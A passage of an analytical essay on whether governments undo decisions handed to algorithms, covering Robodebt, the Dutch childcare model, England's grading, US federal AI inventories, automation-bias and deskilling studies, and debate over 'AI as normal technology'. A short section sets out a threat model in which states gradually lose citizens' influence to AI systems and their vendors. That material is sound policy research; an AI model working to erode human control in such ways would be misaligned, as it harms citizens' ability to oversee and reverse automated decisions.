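| Robodebt's income averaging, 2019 | Income reports pre-filled with payroll data, 2020 | Recipient can correct the figures | Wages count when paid | 1 |
| Robodebt, 2019 (a different decision) | Aged-care assessment tool, 2025 | None for assessors; limited review route due January 2027 | None in force; general framework promised | 6 |
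| Dutch childcare risk model, 2019 | Pilots of a rent-benefit selection model, running in 2024 | Officials make the final decision | Ruling against the use of nationality | 5 |
| SyRI, 2020 | Data-sharing law for named partnerships, in force 2025 | Officials make the final decision | Safeguards written into the law | 5 |
| England's grading model, 2020 | None | Teachers, then examiners | AI may not be the sole marker | No successor |
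| Amsterdam's Smart Check, 2023 | None | Caseworkers decide | None | No successor |
| Arkansas home-care algorithm, 2018 | Standardised tiers and task times, 2019 | Nurses, within set times | Public notice before adoption | 1 |
| PredPol in Los Angeles, 2020 | Data-informed patrols, 2020 | Commanders decide | None | Under 1 |

The aged-care tool fits the net-growth claim best, because Australia ended one system and then automated a different, arguably more delicate decision with fewer checks. The Dutch rent-benefit pilots also fit, as does Arkansas to a lesser extent. The payroll row is a case of re-delegation with no obvious loss to anyone, so growth in automation does not necessarily mean harm to citizens. SyRI's successor and the Los Angeles patrols are harder to place because they leave more of the choice to people than the systems they replaced.

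Restraint has lasted only in England's exam grading and Amsterdam's welfare checks. In both cases the public body still had people doing the work. England's examiners had missed two summers of marking, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had never stopped. Keeping staff can't be the whole explanation, because Australia's aged-care assessors are also still at work. The difference is that the Australian government was using its algorithm to ration care, while neither Ofqual nor Amsterdam expected an algorithm to hold down spending on the people assessed.

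## How many systems are cancelled, and how many stay

Almost every system described so far became known because someone fought over it. The no-return claim, that governments almost never take back decisions they have handed to machines, also applies to systems nobody fought over, so testing it requires counting the systems governments kept as well as those they dropped. Two research teams have collected cases of cancelled systems, and a few governments have begun to list the systems they use.

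### Sixty-one cancelled systems

The larger collection comes from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 paused or cancelled systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Between February and September 2020, they asked researchers and campaign groups in each country for examples and searched news reports, government documents and organisations' websites. They then studied 12 cases in depth and interviewed 23 people.

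Only about half of the 61 cases are rollbacks of systems a government was already using. Public bodies dropped 31 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases are bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, many of them on facial recognition by the police. Banning a tool the police don't have keeps a decision with people, which is a small point against the net-growth claim, but it doesn't undo any delegation. Redden and colleagues warn that some of these police forces may already have tried the technology through a supplier such as Clearview AI. A few of the bans may therefore have ended unrecorded use.

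The team recorded every factor that contributed to each case, so the totals overlap. Officials' own doubts about whether the system worked were a factor in 31 cases, protest or criticism from civil society in 26, critical journalism in 24 and legal action in 19. Nine of those 19 legal actions were bans passed by city councils, not court cases, which leaves about ten lawsuits and formal complaints.

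Among the 31 systems already in use, critical media coverage played a part in 17 cancellations, and a government review or legal challenge in 18. Redden and colleagues conclude that governments usually stop a running system only after outside pressure. That may be right, but their search method would produce the same pattern, because searching newspapers finds the cancellations that newspapers covered and is likely to miss those where an agency let a software contract lapse.

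Doubts about effectiveness are prominent, which fits the threshold claim. But a list of cancelled systems can't confirm that governments cancel poor systems more readily than good ones, because it doesn't include the good systems they kept.

### Systems that survived a campaign

Johnson and colleagues compared 40 contested systems, of which 24 had been abandoned and 16 were still in use when they wrote in early 2024. They started with cases they knew, read every entry up to the end of 2023 in three databases of AI incidents, consulted activists and academics, and searched for cases outside the US and Europe. They then chose 40 that covered many fields and had enough public documents to build a timeline. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer raised new themes. The set includes commercial chatbots and hiring tools as well as welfare and policing systems.

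The counting rule affects the totals. A product used in many places counts as one system, and it counts as abandoned if a single user dropped it. PredPol, the crime-prediction software that Los Angeles gave up in 2020, therefore appears among the 24 abandoned systems, although dozens of American police departments had contracts for it. A month after Los Angeles stopped using it, the company changed its name to Geolitica, and another police-technology firm later bought some of its intellectual property and kept versions of the software in use. Takaful, a program in Jordan that allocates cash to poor families, counts as still in use, although officials had changed it after complaints so that it predicted only whether a family qualified and no longer how much the family should get.

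Stand-alone products were much easier to abandon than systems on which other parts of an organisation depended. Two days after a viral post showed its chatbot giving dieting advice, an American eating-disorder charity announced that it would shut the bot down. When courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people for benefits, officials rushed to set up another process, which could mean training human assessors from scratch. This contrast is the best comparative evidence that dependent systems and lost staff slow a rollback. But people who use a chatbot also know it is there and can stop using it, while many benefit claimants don't know that an algorithm is assessing them, which Johnson and colleagues list as a separate reason for delay. With only 40 cases, chosen for their documentation, nobody can separate the two effects.

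Endings imposed by courts or regulators took significantly longer than the others, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's home-care budgets, and their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time before the state settled. Johnson and colleagues infer that legislators can stop a system faster by passing a ban than lawyers can by suing under existing law. The comparison is a little unfair to the courts, because agencies that give way early never reach them, and part of the delay comes from the stubbornness of the agencies that remain.

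Most owners who abandoned a system after using it did not review its past decisions. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, companies did not reconsider job applications that software had rejected, and Oregon did not reopen child-welfare cases after it dropped a tool for screening calls. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care its algorithm had cut, and nothing to the hundreds of others in the same position. Australia, the Netherlands and the UK were unusual in making corrections or paying compensation on a large scale, so the best-known reversals probably lead people to overestimate how much governments repair.

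A collection built from published accounts also contains their mistakes. Johnson and colleagues, for example, repeat a common one by confusing SyRI with the childcare-benefits model when they describe the Dutch court ruling.

### The missing total

Neither collection gives a cancellation rate. The 61 cancellations that Redden and colleagues found would be a fifth of all systems if governments in the countries they searched had been running 300, but only 0.2% if they had been running 30,000. Nobody knew the total in 2020, because most governments kept no list. The 24 out of 40 in the other collection is a success rate for well-documented campaigns, and it is generous because one user's withdrawal is enough to count as a success.

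The collections could overstate or understate how often systems are cancelled. Both teams would miss a tool that worked without complaint for fifteen years, and they would also miss tools that agencies dropped without telling anyone. Pittsburgh began a trial of predictive policing in February 2017, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, when the researchers who had run it published a paper. Students then campaigned against it, and in June 2020 the city said that the trial had ended. If the researchers had not published, the trial could have started and finished without appearing in any collection.

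Redden and colleagues recommend public registers, which could supply the missing total. When they published, Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York already had registers, and France was building one. The UK had launched a transparency standard in November 2021, under which public bodies describe their algorithms. The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022.

These registers came too late to cover the best-known cases. The Dutch benefits office had shut down its risk model more than two years before the national register opened, and England had dropped its grading model over a year before the UK standard appeared. Agencies also have little reason to register a system they have already given up. To calculate a retirement rate, researchers would need a register that lists the same agencies' systems at two dates and still includes the discontinued ones at the second.

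### What American agencies retired

The US federal government comes closest to meeting those conditions. Since an executive order of December 2020, later written into statute, most civilian agencies have had to list their uses of AI every year, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, merges the lists. *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, from the federal technology news site FedScoop, gives totals of roughly 700 for 2023 and 2,133 for 2024. A lower 2024 figure of 1,757 also circulates. It is the count in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) on 17 December, the day after submissions were due. The list grew by 69% in 2025, but it appears to have doubled if measured from the lower figure.

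AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of the government's own file for 2025, counts 3,611 uses:

| Stage | Uses | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| No stage given | 338 | 9% |

The 9% for retired uses is not a yearly retirement rate, because the list includes all the uses that agencies added in 2025. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a retired use as one that appeared in the previous year's inventory and whose "development and/or use has since been discontinued". Agencies report it as retired once and can then leave it out. The right comparison is therefore with the 2024 list:

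$$\frac{314}{2{,}133} \approx 14.7\%$$

On these figures, agencies gave up about one in seven of their listed AI uses within a year. At that pace, they would give up half of any year's list in a little over four years.

The figure is rough. Some of the 2,133 entries had probably been retired already, which would make the true rate higher. Agencies may also delete an entry that no longer meets the criteria for inclusion, without calling it retired. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study, could match only somewhat more than 1,000 uses by agency and name between the two years. That leaves the fate of perhaps half the 2024 list uncertain. Agencies may have renamed, merged or dropped those uses. OMB wants each use to keep a permanent identifier, but some agencies don't assign identifiers, and the combined lists for 2023 and 2024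 left them out.

"Retired" also covers much more than rollback. An agency must report a tool as retired even if it stopped developing it before anyone used it, and the totals don't show how many of the 314 were ever in service. Most of the entries have little to do with decisions about people. A research agency that drops an image-sorting program, for example, hasn't returned a decision to a person. Science is the largest category, with 758 uses, followed by administration with 424 and IT with 394. Only 56 concern benefits processing.

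However, the inventory leaves out the kinds of systems that caused the scandals. It covers only AI, so Robodebt's fixed arithmetic would probably not qualify. Michigan's fraud system and Arkansas's home-care algorithm belonged to states, which do not report to OMB. Defence and intelligence uses are exempt, and according to the Brookings study, the lists omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office set up by the Trump administration in 2025. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, also checked 20 agencies' early inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15.

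A loss of one in seven a year would still be hard to reconcile with the broadest no-return claim. Federal agencies routinely abandon AI projects. The evidence supports the net-growth claim better. The list grew by 1,478 entries in 2025, and since the retired ones were still on it, at least that many entries were new, nearly five for every retirement. NASA accounts for 407 of the increase. It reported 425 uses, up from 18 the year before, and a spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had begun to include research projects. Without NASA, there were still more than three new entries for each retired one. Better reporting probably explains some of those too, so the ratio of new systems to retired ones may be smaller, but it would take a great deal of misreporting to bring it down to one.

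### A deadline to comply or stop

The 445 entries that agencies classed as "high-impact" matter most for the ratchet. In these uses, the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on someone's rights or safety. In an April 2025 memo, OMB gave agencies a year to put safeguards in place, including testing before use, an assessment of the effects, continuous monitoring, a fail-safe and a way to appeal. Agencies were supposed to "safely discontinue" any use that didn't comply by 3 April 2026.

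Unlike most of the earlier cases, this one began when a government ordered its own agencies to stop unless they could justify continuing. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when the site asked 28 agencies about the order, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* follows up in July.

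| Department or agency | High-impact uses in the 2025 list | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | Four deployed uses retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| Justice | 114 | Behind other agencies in posting an update |
| Homeland Security | 55 | Update posted in July; a few uses relabelled as not high-impact |
| State | 3 | One pilot retired |
| NASA | 1 | Non-compliant uses removed, number not given |
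| Labor | None identified | Non-compliant uses paused or discontinued, number not given |

Some agencies discontinued uses, but the counted cases total at most five, or about 1% of the high-impact list. Even these are uncertain. Moving a tool back to pre-deployment may only be a pause, and a State Department spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing, although its inventory listed the pilot as retired. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, said it had not had to end any use.

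A low number of cancellations would be good news if it meant that agencies had complied. Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 deployed uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and few patients would want a hospital to switch those off over missing paperwork. But the Brookings study found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information on risk. AI Analytics found that only 16 of the 445 have an established way to appeal. OMB asks for these details only when a use is fully deployed, though, so many of the blanks belong to tools that agencies weren't using yet. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, while its inventory showed unfinished monitoring and no completed independent review.

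Agencies could also avoid the deadline by deciding that a use was not high-impact. Of the uses the Brookings study could match between 2024 and 2025, 32 had lost the stricter label and eight had gained it. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The Department of Health and Human Services listed nearly 450 uses and called two of them high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* reported that every use the department had marked for extra care the year before no longer had the stricter label. One of them processes border-agency data about the parents and guardians of children separated from their families. Homeland Security's border agency downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the safeguards information it had already published.

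Some of these changes may be correct. Under President Biden, the stricter rules applied to AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome, and the Trump administration narrowed this to AI that is a principal basis for one. Agencies cited the new wording in more than half of the downgrades in the Brookings study. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that this line is hard to draw when a person works with a machine's output, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all. An agency using a model like the Dutch childcare one could argue that the model isn't high-impact, because a reviewer always made the final decision.

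The deadline is therefore modest evidence that agencies keep systems that affect people's rights, even when their own government has told them to comply or stop. It doesn't show that they couldn't have stopped, because agencies judged for themselves whether the rule applied to them and whether they had met it, and relabelling a tool is much easier than replacing it.

### Systems on no list

Government automation can be extensive without any public count, as in Australia. The country's freedom of information law, which its information commissioner oversees, requires agencies to publish how they make decisions that affect the public. In October 2025 the commissioner's staff checked the websites of 23 agencies legally authorised to let computer programs make decisions, to see whether an ordinary person could find out with a few simple searches if an agency was using that authority.

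The OAIC reported in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* (January 2026) that four of the 23 agencies disclosed in the required documents that they automated decisions, but didn't clearly explain how they used automation. Nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made them, and ten didn't mention them. None of the 23 had published a policy or guidelines on automated decisions.

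Legal authority to automate doesn't prove use, so this doesn't mean that 19 agencies were hiding something. The commissioner's staff didn't ask the agencies but searched media reports and official reviews for signs of undisclosed automation, which they found for only two. They could not tell whether the other 17 had any. The report doesn't name the agencies, but iTnews says they are understood to include the tax office and Services Australia, the two bodies whose data matching continued after Robodebt.

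An Australian cancellation rate can't be calculated, because the number of agencies to count is somewhere between four and 23 and there is no list of systems at any of them. A rate would also miss cancellations by agencies that don't disclose their systems, since people can't notice the end of a system they never knew about. Robodebt became public only because it sent letters to hundreds of thousands of people. A program that ranks files for review could start and end without the public knowing.

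The commissioner's staff could count only the legal permissions, and found 64 statutes that allow agencies to automate decisions. An early example, from 2001, lets the head of the social security department use computer programs to make any decision that an officer could make under social security law. The provision remained in force after Robodebt, which failed because of income averaging, not because it used computers. Parliament has added similar provisions over the past 25 years. Legal authority to automate has therefore grown, and it is also what governments in the earlier cases withdrew least often. However, a count taken at a single date can't show how many such provisions Parliament has repealed.

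The commissioner recommended that agencies publish the statutes that let them automate decisions, say whether they use those statutes, and list the decisions involved. If agencies did this every year and kept discontinued systems on the list, researchers could calculate a cancellation rate for systems that make decisions about people.

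## Experiments on why delegation might persist

A cancellation rate would show how often governments give up automated systems, but not why they keep the rest. Some proposed reasons concern individual behavior, which researchers can test. An agency that keeps all its staff may still not return to human decisions if the staff copy the machine's advice, lose the ability to work without it or stop overruling it. Public anger at automated mistakes would make rollbacks more likely if people judge machines more harshly than they judge officials.

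### Deference to the machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount the evidence against it. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that research on AI in government has to take such biases seriously. They had already tested for automation bias in three Dutch experiments, which predate current language models. In the first, about 600 members of the public saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when they thought it came from an algorithm.

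The second experiment, with about 900 people, gave the same result. This time the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either an algorithm or a person, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

For the third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited more than 1,300 civil servants shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal. The civil servants didn't favour the algorithm over the expert either, and the ethnic pattern was absent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no responses from civil servants before the scandal for comparison. Officials may always have been more careful than the public, or more careful about what they say in surveys. Even if the scandal did make individual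 officials more alert, it didn't stop the benefits office from starting work on a new selection model in 2020.

These experiments compared deference to an algorithm with deference to an expert, so people could have given too much weight to both. If so, an office that replaced its software with a consultant's report would still defer too much.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the recent experiment closest to the work of a benefits office. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, without using Google or a chatbot of their own. A control group saw only the questions, while the others also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance so they could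 control how often the chatbot was wrong.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% |

Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds on the easy questions, where the control group did best. If 75 out of 100 caseworkers would have answered such a question correctly on their own, only about 25 would after seeing a wrong suggestion.

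They also ignored good advice on the hardest questions, where the control group scored 22%. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65% on these questions, although they could have scored 100% by copying it. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". It suggests that the caseworkers couldn't tell good advice from bad, which is a different problem from trusting the machine too much.

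The experiment has limits. The clients were hypothetical, and 37% of the participants failed an attention check (the researchers kept them in, arguing that real caseworkers are distracted too). These caseworkers also don't decide who gets benefits, which is the job of agency staff with more training in the rules.

Military cadets seem to be harder to mislead than the general public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares about 1,600 members of the American public with some 500 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9.0% of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, and the cadets' training didn't seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice.

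The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, but that its size and duration vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. It also notes that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. An official who has personally caught a system making a serious mistake may therefore stay wary for longer than one who has read about a scandal in another department. I know of no experiment that compares the two, and the Dutch experiment can't show whether they differ.

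Reliance doesn't always grow with exposure. Nava built a real chatbot for caseworkers like those in the Los Angeles experiment and gave it to 61 of them for 14 weeks. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) reports that about 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time but held up best where managers kept encouraging it. The report comes from the developer, which had no reason to understate use. But unlike a reviewer whose files arrive already ranked by software, these caseworkers could choose to stop using the tool.

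### Skill without the tool

The best-known evidence that people lose a skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It was switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the software arrived.

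Before, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795), and afterwards in 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it could be small or large. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

The study did not randomise doctors to periods with or without AI, however, so other changes that winter could have contributed. The researchers adjusted for the later patients being slightly younger and more often male, but Zhou (2025), a specialist who reviewed the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. She also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of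 clinical AI, likewise warned against blaming AI alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI and found only this study.

A drop of a fifth within about three months, among people with decades of practice, looks to me more like a change in attention than forgetting. Zhou cites research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when the software was on. Doctors used to waiting for a marker may search less thoroughly when there isn't one. If so, their skill should return once the software is permanently removed.

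A Norwegian trial tested almost exactly that. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the software was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a cruder measure than the Polish one because it doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the polyp was.

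| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software, and neither group was significantly better or worse after it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues think the difference from Poland comes from timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their performance, so the loss may be temporary. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is unlikely to come from rival research groups.

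The trial is reassuring but doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Starting from 28.3%, the lower end means a detection rate of

$$\frac{0.76 \times \frac{0.283}{0.717}}{1 + 0.76 \times \frac{0.283}{0.717}} \approx 23\%$$

This is a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), and they were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better than those trained conventionally, but the study included only six endoscopists.

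There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of benefit caseworkers or lawyers. Colonoscopy is a poor comparison in at least one respect, because the doctors kept doing the procedure and lost, at most, some vigilance. When an agency fully automates a decision, its staff stop doing that work altogether and may leave. Benefit rules also change, so a caseworker who returns after five years has to learn new law as well as recover old habits. On the other hand, a new caseworker can learn from a manual and a few months of supervised files, whereas an inexperienced endoscopist may need hundreds of examinations. The medical evidence may therefore understate how much skill an agency loses and overstate how long it takes to replace.

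A benefits office could run the Norwegian trial itself. American states already recheck samples of food-benefit cases for errors, and Gosciak and colleagues used those records to write their questions. A state that withdrew a tool could compare its error rates before, during and after the tool's use.

### Using the override

Australia's aged-care assessors can't overrule their algorithm, but officials elsewhere usually can, and older American research suggests that they do. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes workers on a child-abuse hotline who saw a risk score for each family while deciding whether to investigate. For a time, a fault produced wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. Presumably they noticed that the score didn't fit what they knew about the family.

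Overruling a machine doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of earlier research, found that American judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice but typically make worse decisions when they do. In experiments, people also showed racial bias in how they used the advice. The 2026 results are consistent with this, since both the caseworkers and the cadets rejected a lot of correct advice.

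Judges face more public blame than almost any other official, yet they still depart from automated advice. This doesn't fit the prediction that officials will stop using their override for fear of being blamed for a wrong call. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises research which found that people rely on automated advice more when a task is complex and time is short, and less when they have to answer to others for the result. Unlike judges, who answer to the public by name, reviewers with a queue of files and no public profile work in the conditions where deference is most likely, and hardly anyone has studied them.

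Bad overrides could also make delegation harder to undo, which the deference argument doesn't cover. If officials often overrule the system and make its results less accurate or more expensive, a government has a respectable reason to take the power away, which it would not have if officials never used it. Australia's health department defended its ban on overrides in roughly those terms.

### Whom the public blames

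There is much less evidence on public reaction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc list how citizens respond to algorithmic decisions as one of the main subjects that still need research. An experiment could tell people about a family that wrongly lost its benefit, attributing the mistake to software in half the cases and to an official in the other half, and then ask how angry they are and what the government should do.

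The historical cases can't replace that experiment. English students accepted their teachers' grades after rejecting the model's, although teachers made mistakes too. This might mean that people forgive humans more easily, but it might equally mean that students accepted the teachers' grades because they were higher. The Dutch public was furious about officials and judges for a year before the algorithm became an issue in its own right. Nobody has shown that people judge machines more harshly, but if they do, governments should find automated systems easier to drop than equally bad human procedures, which would weaken the ratchet.

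### What an afternoon in front of a screen can't test

Deference to machines has the best support of these mechanisms, though it is uneven, and people also often stick to their own judgment against a machine's advice. The evidence on lasting skill loss consists of one worrying study and one reassuring trial, neither conducted in an office. There is little evidence that officials stop using their power to override a system.

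Most such experiments are also short. The Los Angeles caseworkers answered one set of questions, so their results can't show whether they would have grown more trusting or more sceptical after a year. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) sorts randomised trials partly by whether they estimate how an algorithm's effect changes as people use it for longer. Trials that only correct for each person making many decisions don't count as estimating this.

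Longer trials inside agencies are possible. *Better Together?* (2025) describes one in child protection, in which researchers randomly chose the families whose risk scores social workers would see. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group. Because one agency handled both groups, the trial could measure the effect of showing workers the scores, but not how they would manage if the agency lost the tool. An agency with many offices could test that by withdrawing a system from one office at a time, in random order, and tracking errors and delays in each.

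Even that would miss the budgetary and legal obstacles, which have the strongest support in the case records. The Australian government had already budgeted for Robodebt's savings, and the rules under the country's new Aged Care Act prescribe the algorithm. Laboratory participants face neither obstacle, and an agency that agrees to a trial withdrawal has already shown that it can switch the system off.

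## Do the reversals show only that crude systems can be undone?

Robodebt, the Dutch risk model and England's grading model all predate the language models that governments now buy. An optimist can say that courts, journalists and voters are still able to take a decision back from a machine, because three governments gave up systems they had meant to keep. A pessimist can answer with the crudeness reply, that these systems were easy to catch and replace, and that a better one would have survived. They agree about what happened, but not about how much of it depended on the machines being bad.

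### The optimist's case

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the general view behind the optimist's position. They argue mostly from self-driving cars, aviation and social media, so how their view applies to benefits offices and exam boards has to be inferred.

Narayanan and Kapoor restate the core of their argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. AI does good or harm when someone deploys it, and many human choices separate a new capability from its effects on society, so people can intervene at many points. Many limits on a system's power also lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by becoming more intelligent. They expect organisations to stay in control because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using, and because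 nobody gives a system consequential decisions until it has proved reliable on less important ones.

On this view, the three reversals are roughly what anyone should have expected. The government had written Robodebt's savings into its budget and defended the scheme for years, but a woman with a A$2,754 debt, represented by a legal-aid lawyer, still brought it down. Dutch judges abandoned a rule they had long upheld, and English students needed only four days to force a reversal. None of this required a new law about AI. The Dutch risk model fits this view least well, because managers dropped it when they needed its reviewers for other work.

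Institutions have also taken back other powers that a government wanted to keep. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions.

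The weak point of this argument is that its main mechanism, competition that rewards careful companies, hardly works in government. Its best example is self-driving cars, where the careful company, Waymo, pulled ahead while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Australia's Department of Human Services had no competitor, and a wrong debt brought in money until somebody contested it. The department also launched its system without requiring evidence that it worked, although officials knew that averaged debts nearly always differed from the ones staff calculated by hand. That leaves only courts, the press and voters to get such systems reversed.

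Narayanan and Kapoor also write that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, which matters because regulators can't keep up with a system that spreads too quickly. Their guide extends their view to similar technologies that nobody calls AI. That scope includes Robodebt, which is a counterexample, since the department went from checking 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 letters a week. A ministry that owns both the software and the caseload can expand a system this quickly because it doesn't have to persuade customers one at a time.

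Their essay explains why some reversals take days and others years. When a car crashes, people know whom to blame, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. When a social media feed harms someone, researchers still argue about whether the feed was responsible, and regulators have been slow to act. The English grades were like the car crash, because each student could compare a teacher's prediction with the result. The Dutch model was more like the feed, because a parent whose payment stopped did not know that a score had triggered the check.

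### The pessimist's case

The reply that reversals show only that crude systems can be undone also has to be reconstructed, mostly from the account of states by Kulveit and colleagues. In its strongest form, it starts from the fact that scandals require failures. The state they worry about may look like a success, with less crime, less petty corruption, more tax revenue and more efficient services, while its citizens gradually lose the ability to influence it. Few people protest against a benefits office that pays the right amount on time. If so, reversals happen only to the systems that matter least for the long-run argument.

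The reversals also depended on institutions that can themselves be influenced. People usually expect the state to restrain companies and public opinion to restrain the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies can also influence the state and the public, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Suppose the companies that sell decision systems come to produce a large share of a country's income, while its journalists and judges rely on similar systems to read documents and interpret the law. The success of the courts and the press in 2019 and 2020 would then be no guide to whether they could force later reversals.

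*AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a similar point about timing. AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that doesn't mean AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

The crudeness reply describes each system as "a simple formula that failed in plain sight while people could still take over." That fits Robodebt well, but it fits the other two less well. The Dutch model had learned its weights from thousands of past applications, and parents couldn't see it. England's grading model was fairly sophisticated, and in Ofqual's tests it was about as consistent as ordinary exam marking. A system's simplicity also doesn't predict whether it survives, since Australia's aged-care tool is as rule-bound as Robodebt and is still in force.

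### Five conditions

Pessimists about undoing delegation have a stronger argument in the circumstances of each reversal than in the design of the software. Five circumstances might have helped the reversals happen.

| Condition | Robodebt | Dutch benefits | England's grades | Aged-care tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims can see the error | Partly; notices left out the calculation | They saw the loss, not the score | Yes, on results day | They see too little help, not the reason |
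| Many victims | About 433,000 | Tens of thousands | About 281,000 lowered grades | Unknown; under 1,000 early review requests |
| Independent court | Forced the end | Ended the all-or-nothing rule, not the model | Reversal came before any ruling | Available, but the rules prescribe the algorithm |
| Fallback capacity | Partial, with temporary staff | Reviewers remained, and the office checked less | Teachers' grades already on file | Assessors still visit |
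| Government needs people's consent | Weakly | Weakly, until the scandal grew | Strongly | Partly; it lost a Senate vote |
| Result | Ended after more than four years | Model stopped after more than six | Ended in four days | Override still missing after a year |

England met nearly all the conditions, and its government gave way fastest. But the conditions aren't enough. In the aged-care case, assessors could take over immediately if the law didn't prescribe the algorithm, so legal authority probably belongs on the list as a sixth condition. Four cases are too few to work out statistically which of the six conditions matter, so the table is more useful for asking what would change if the software improved.

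### A chatbot that New York switched off

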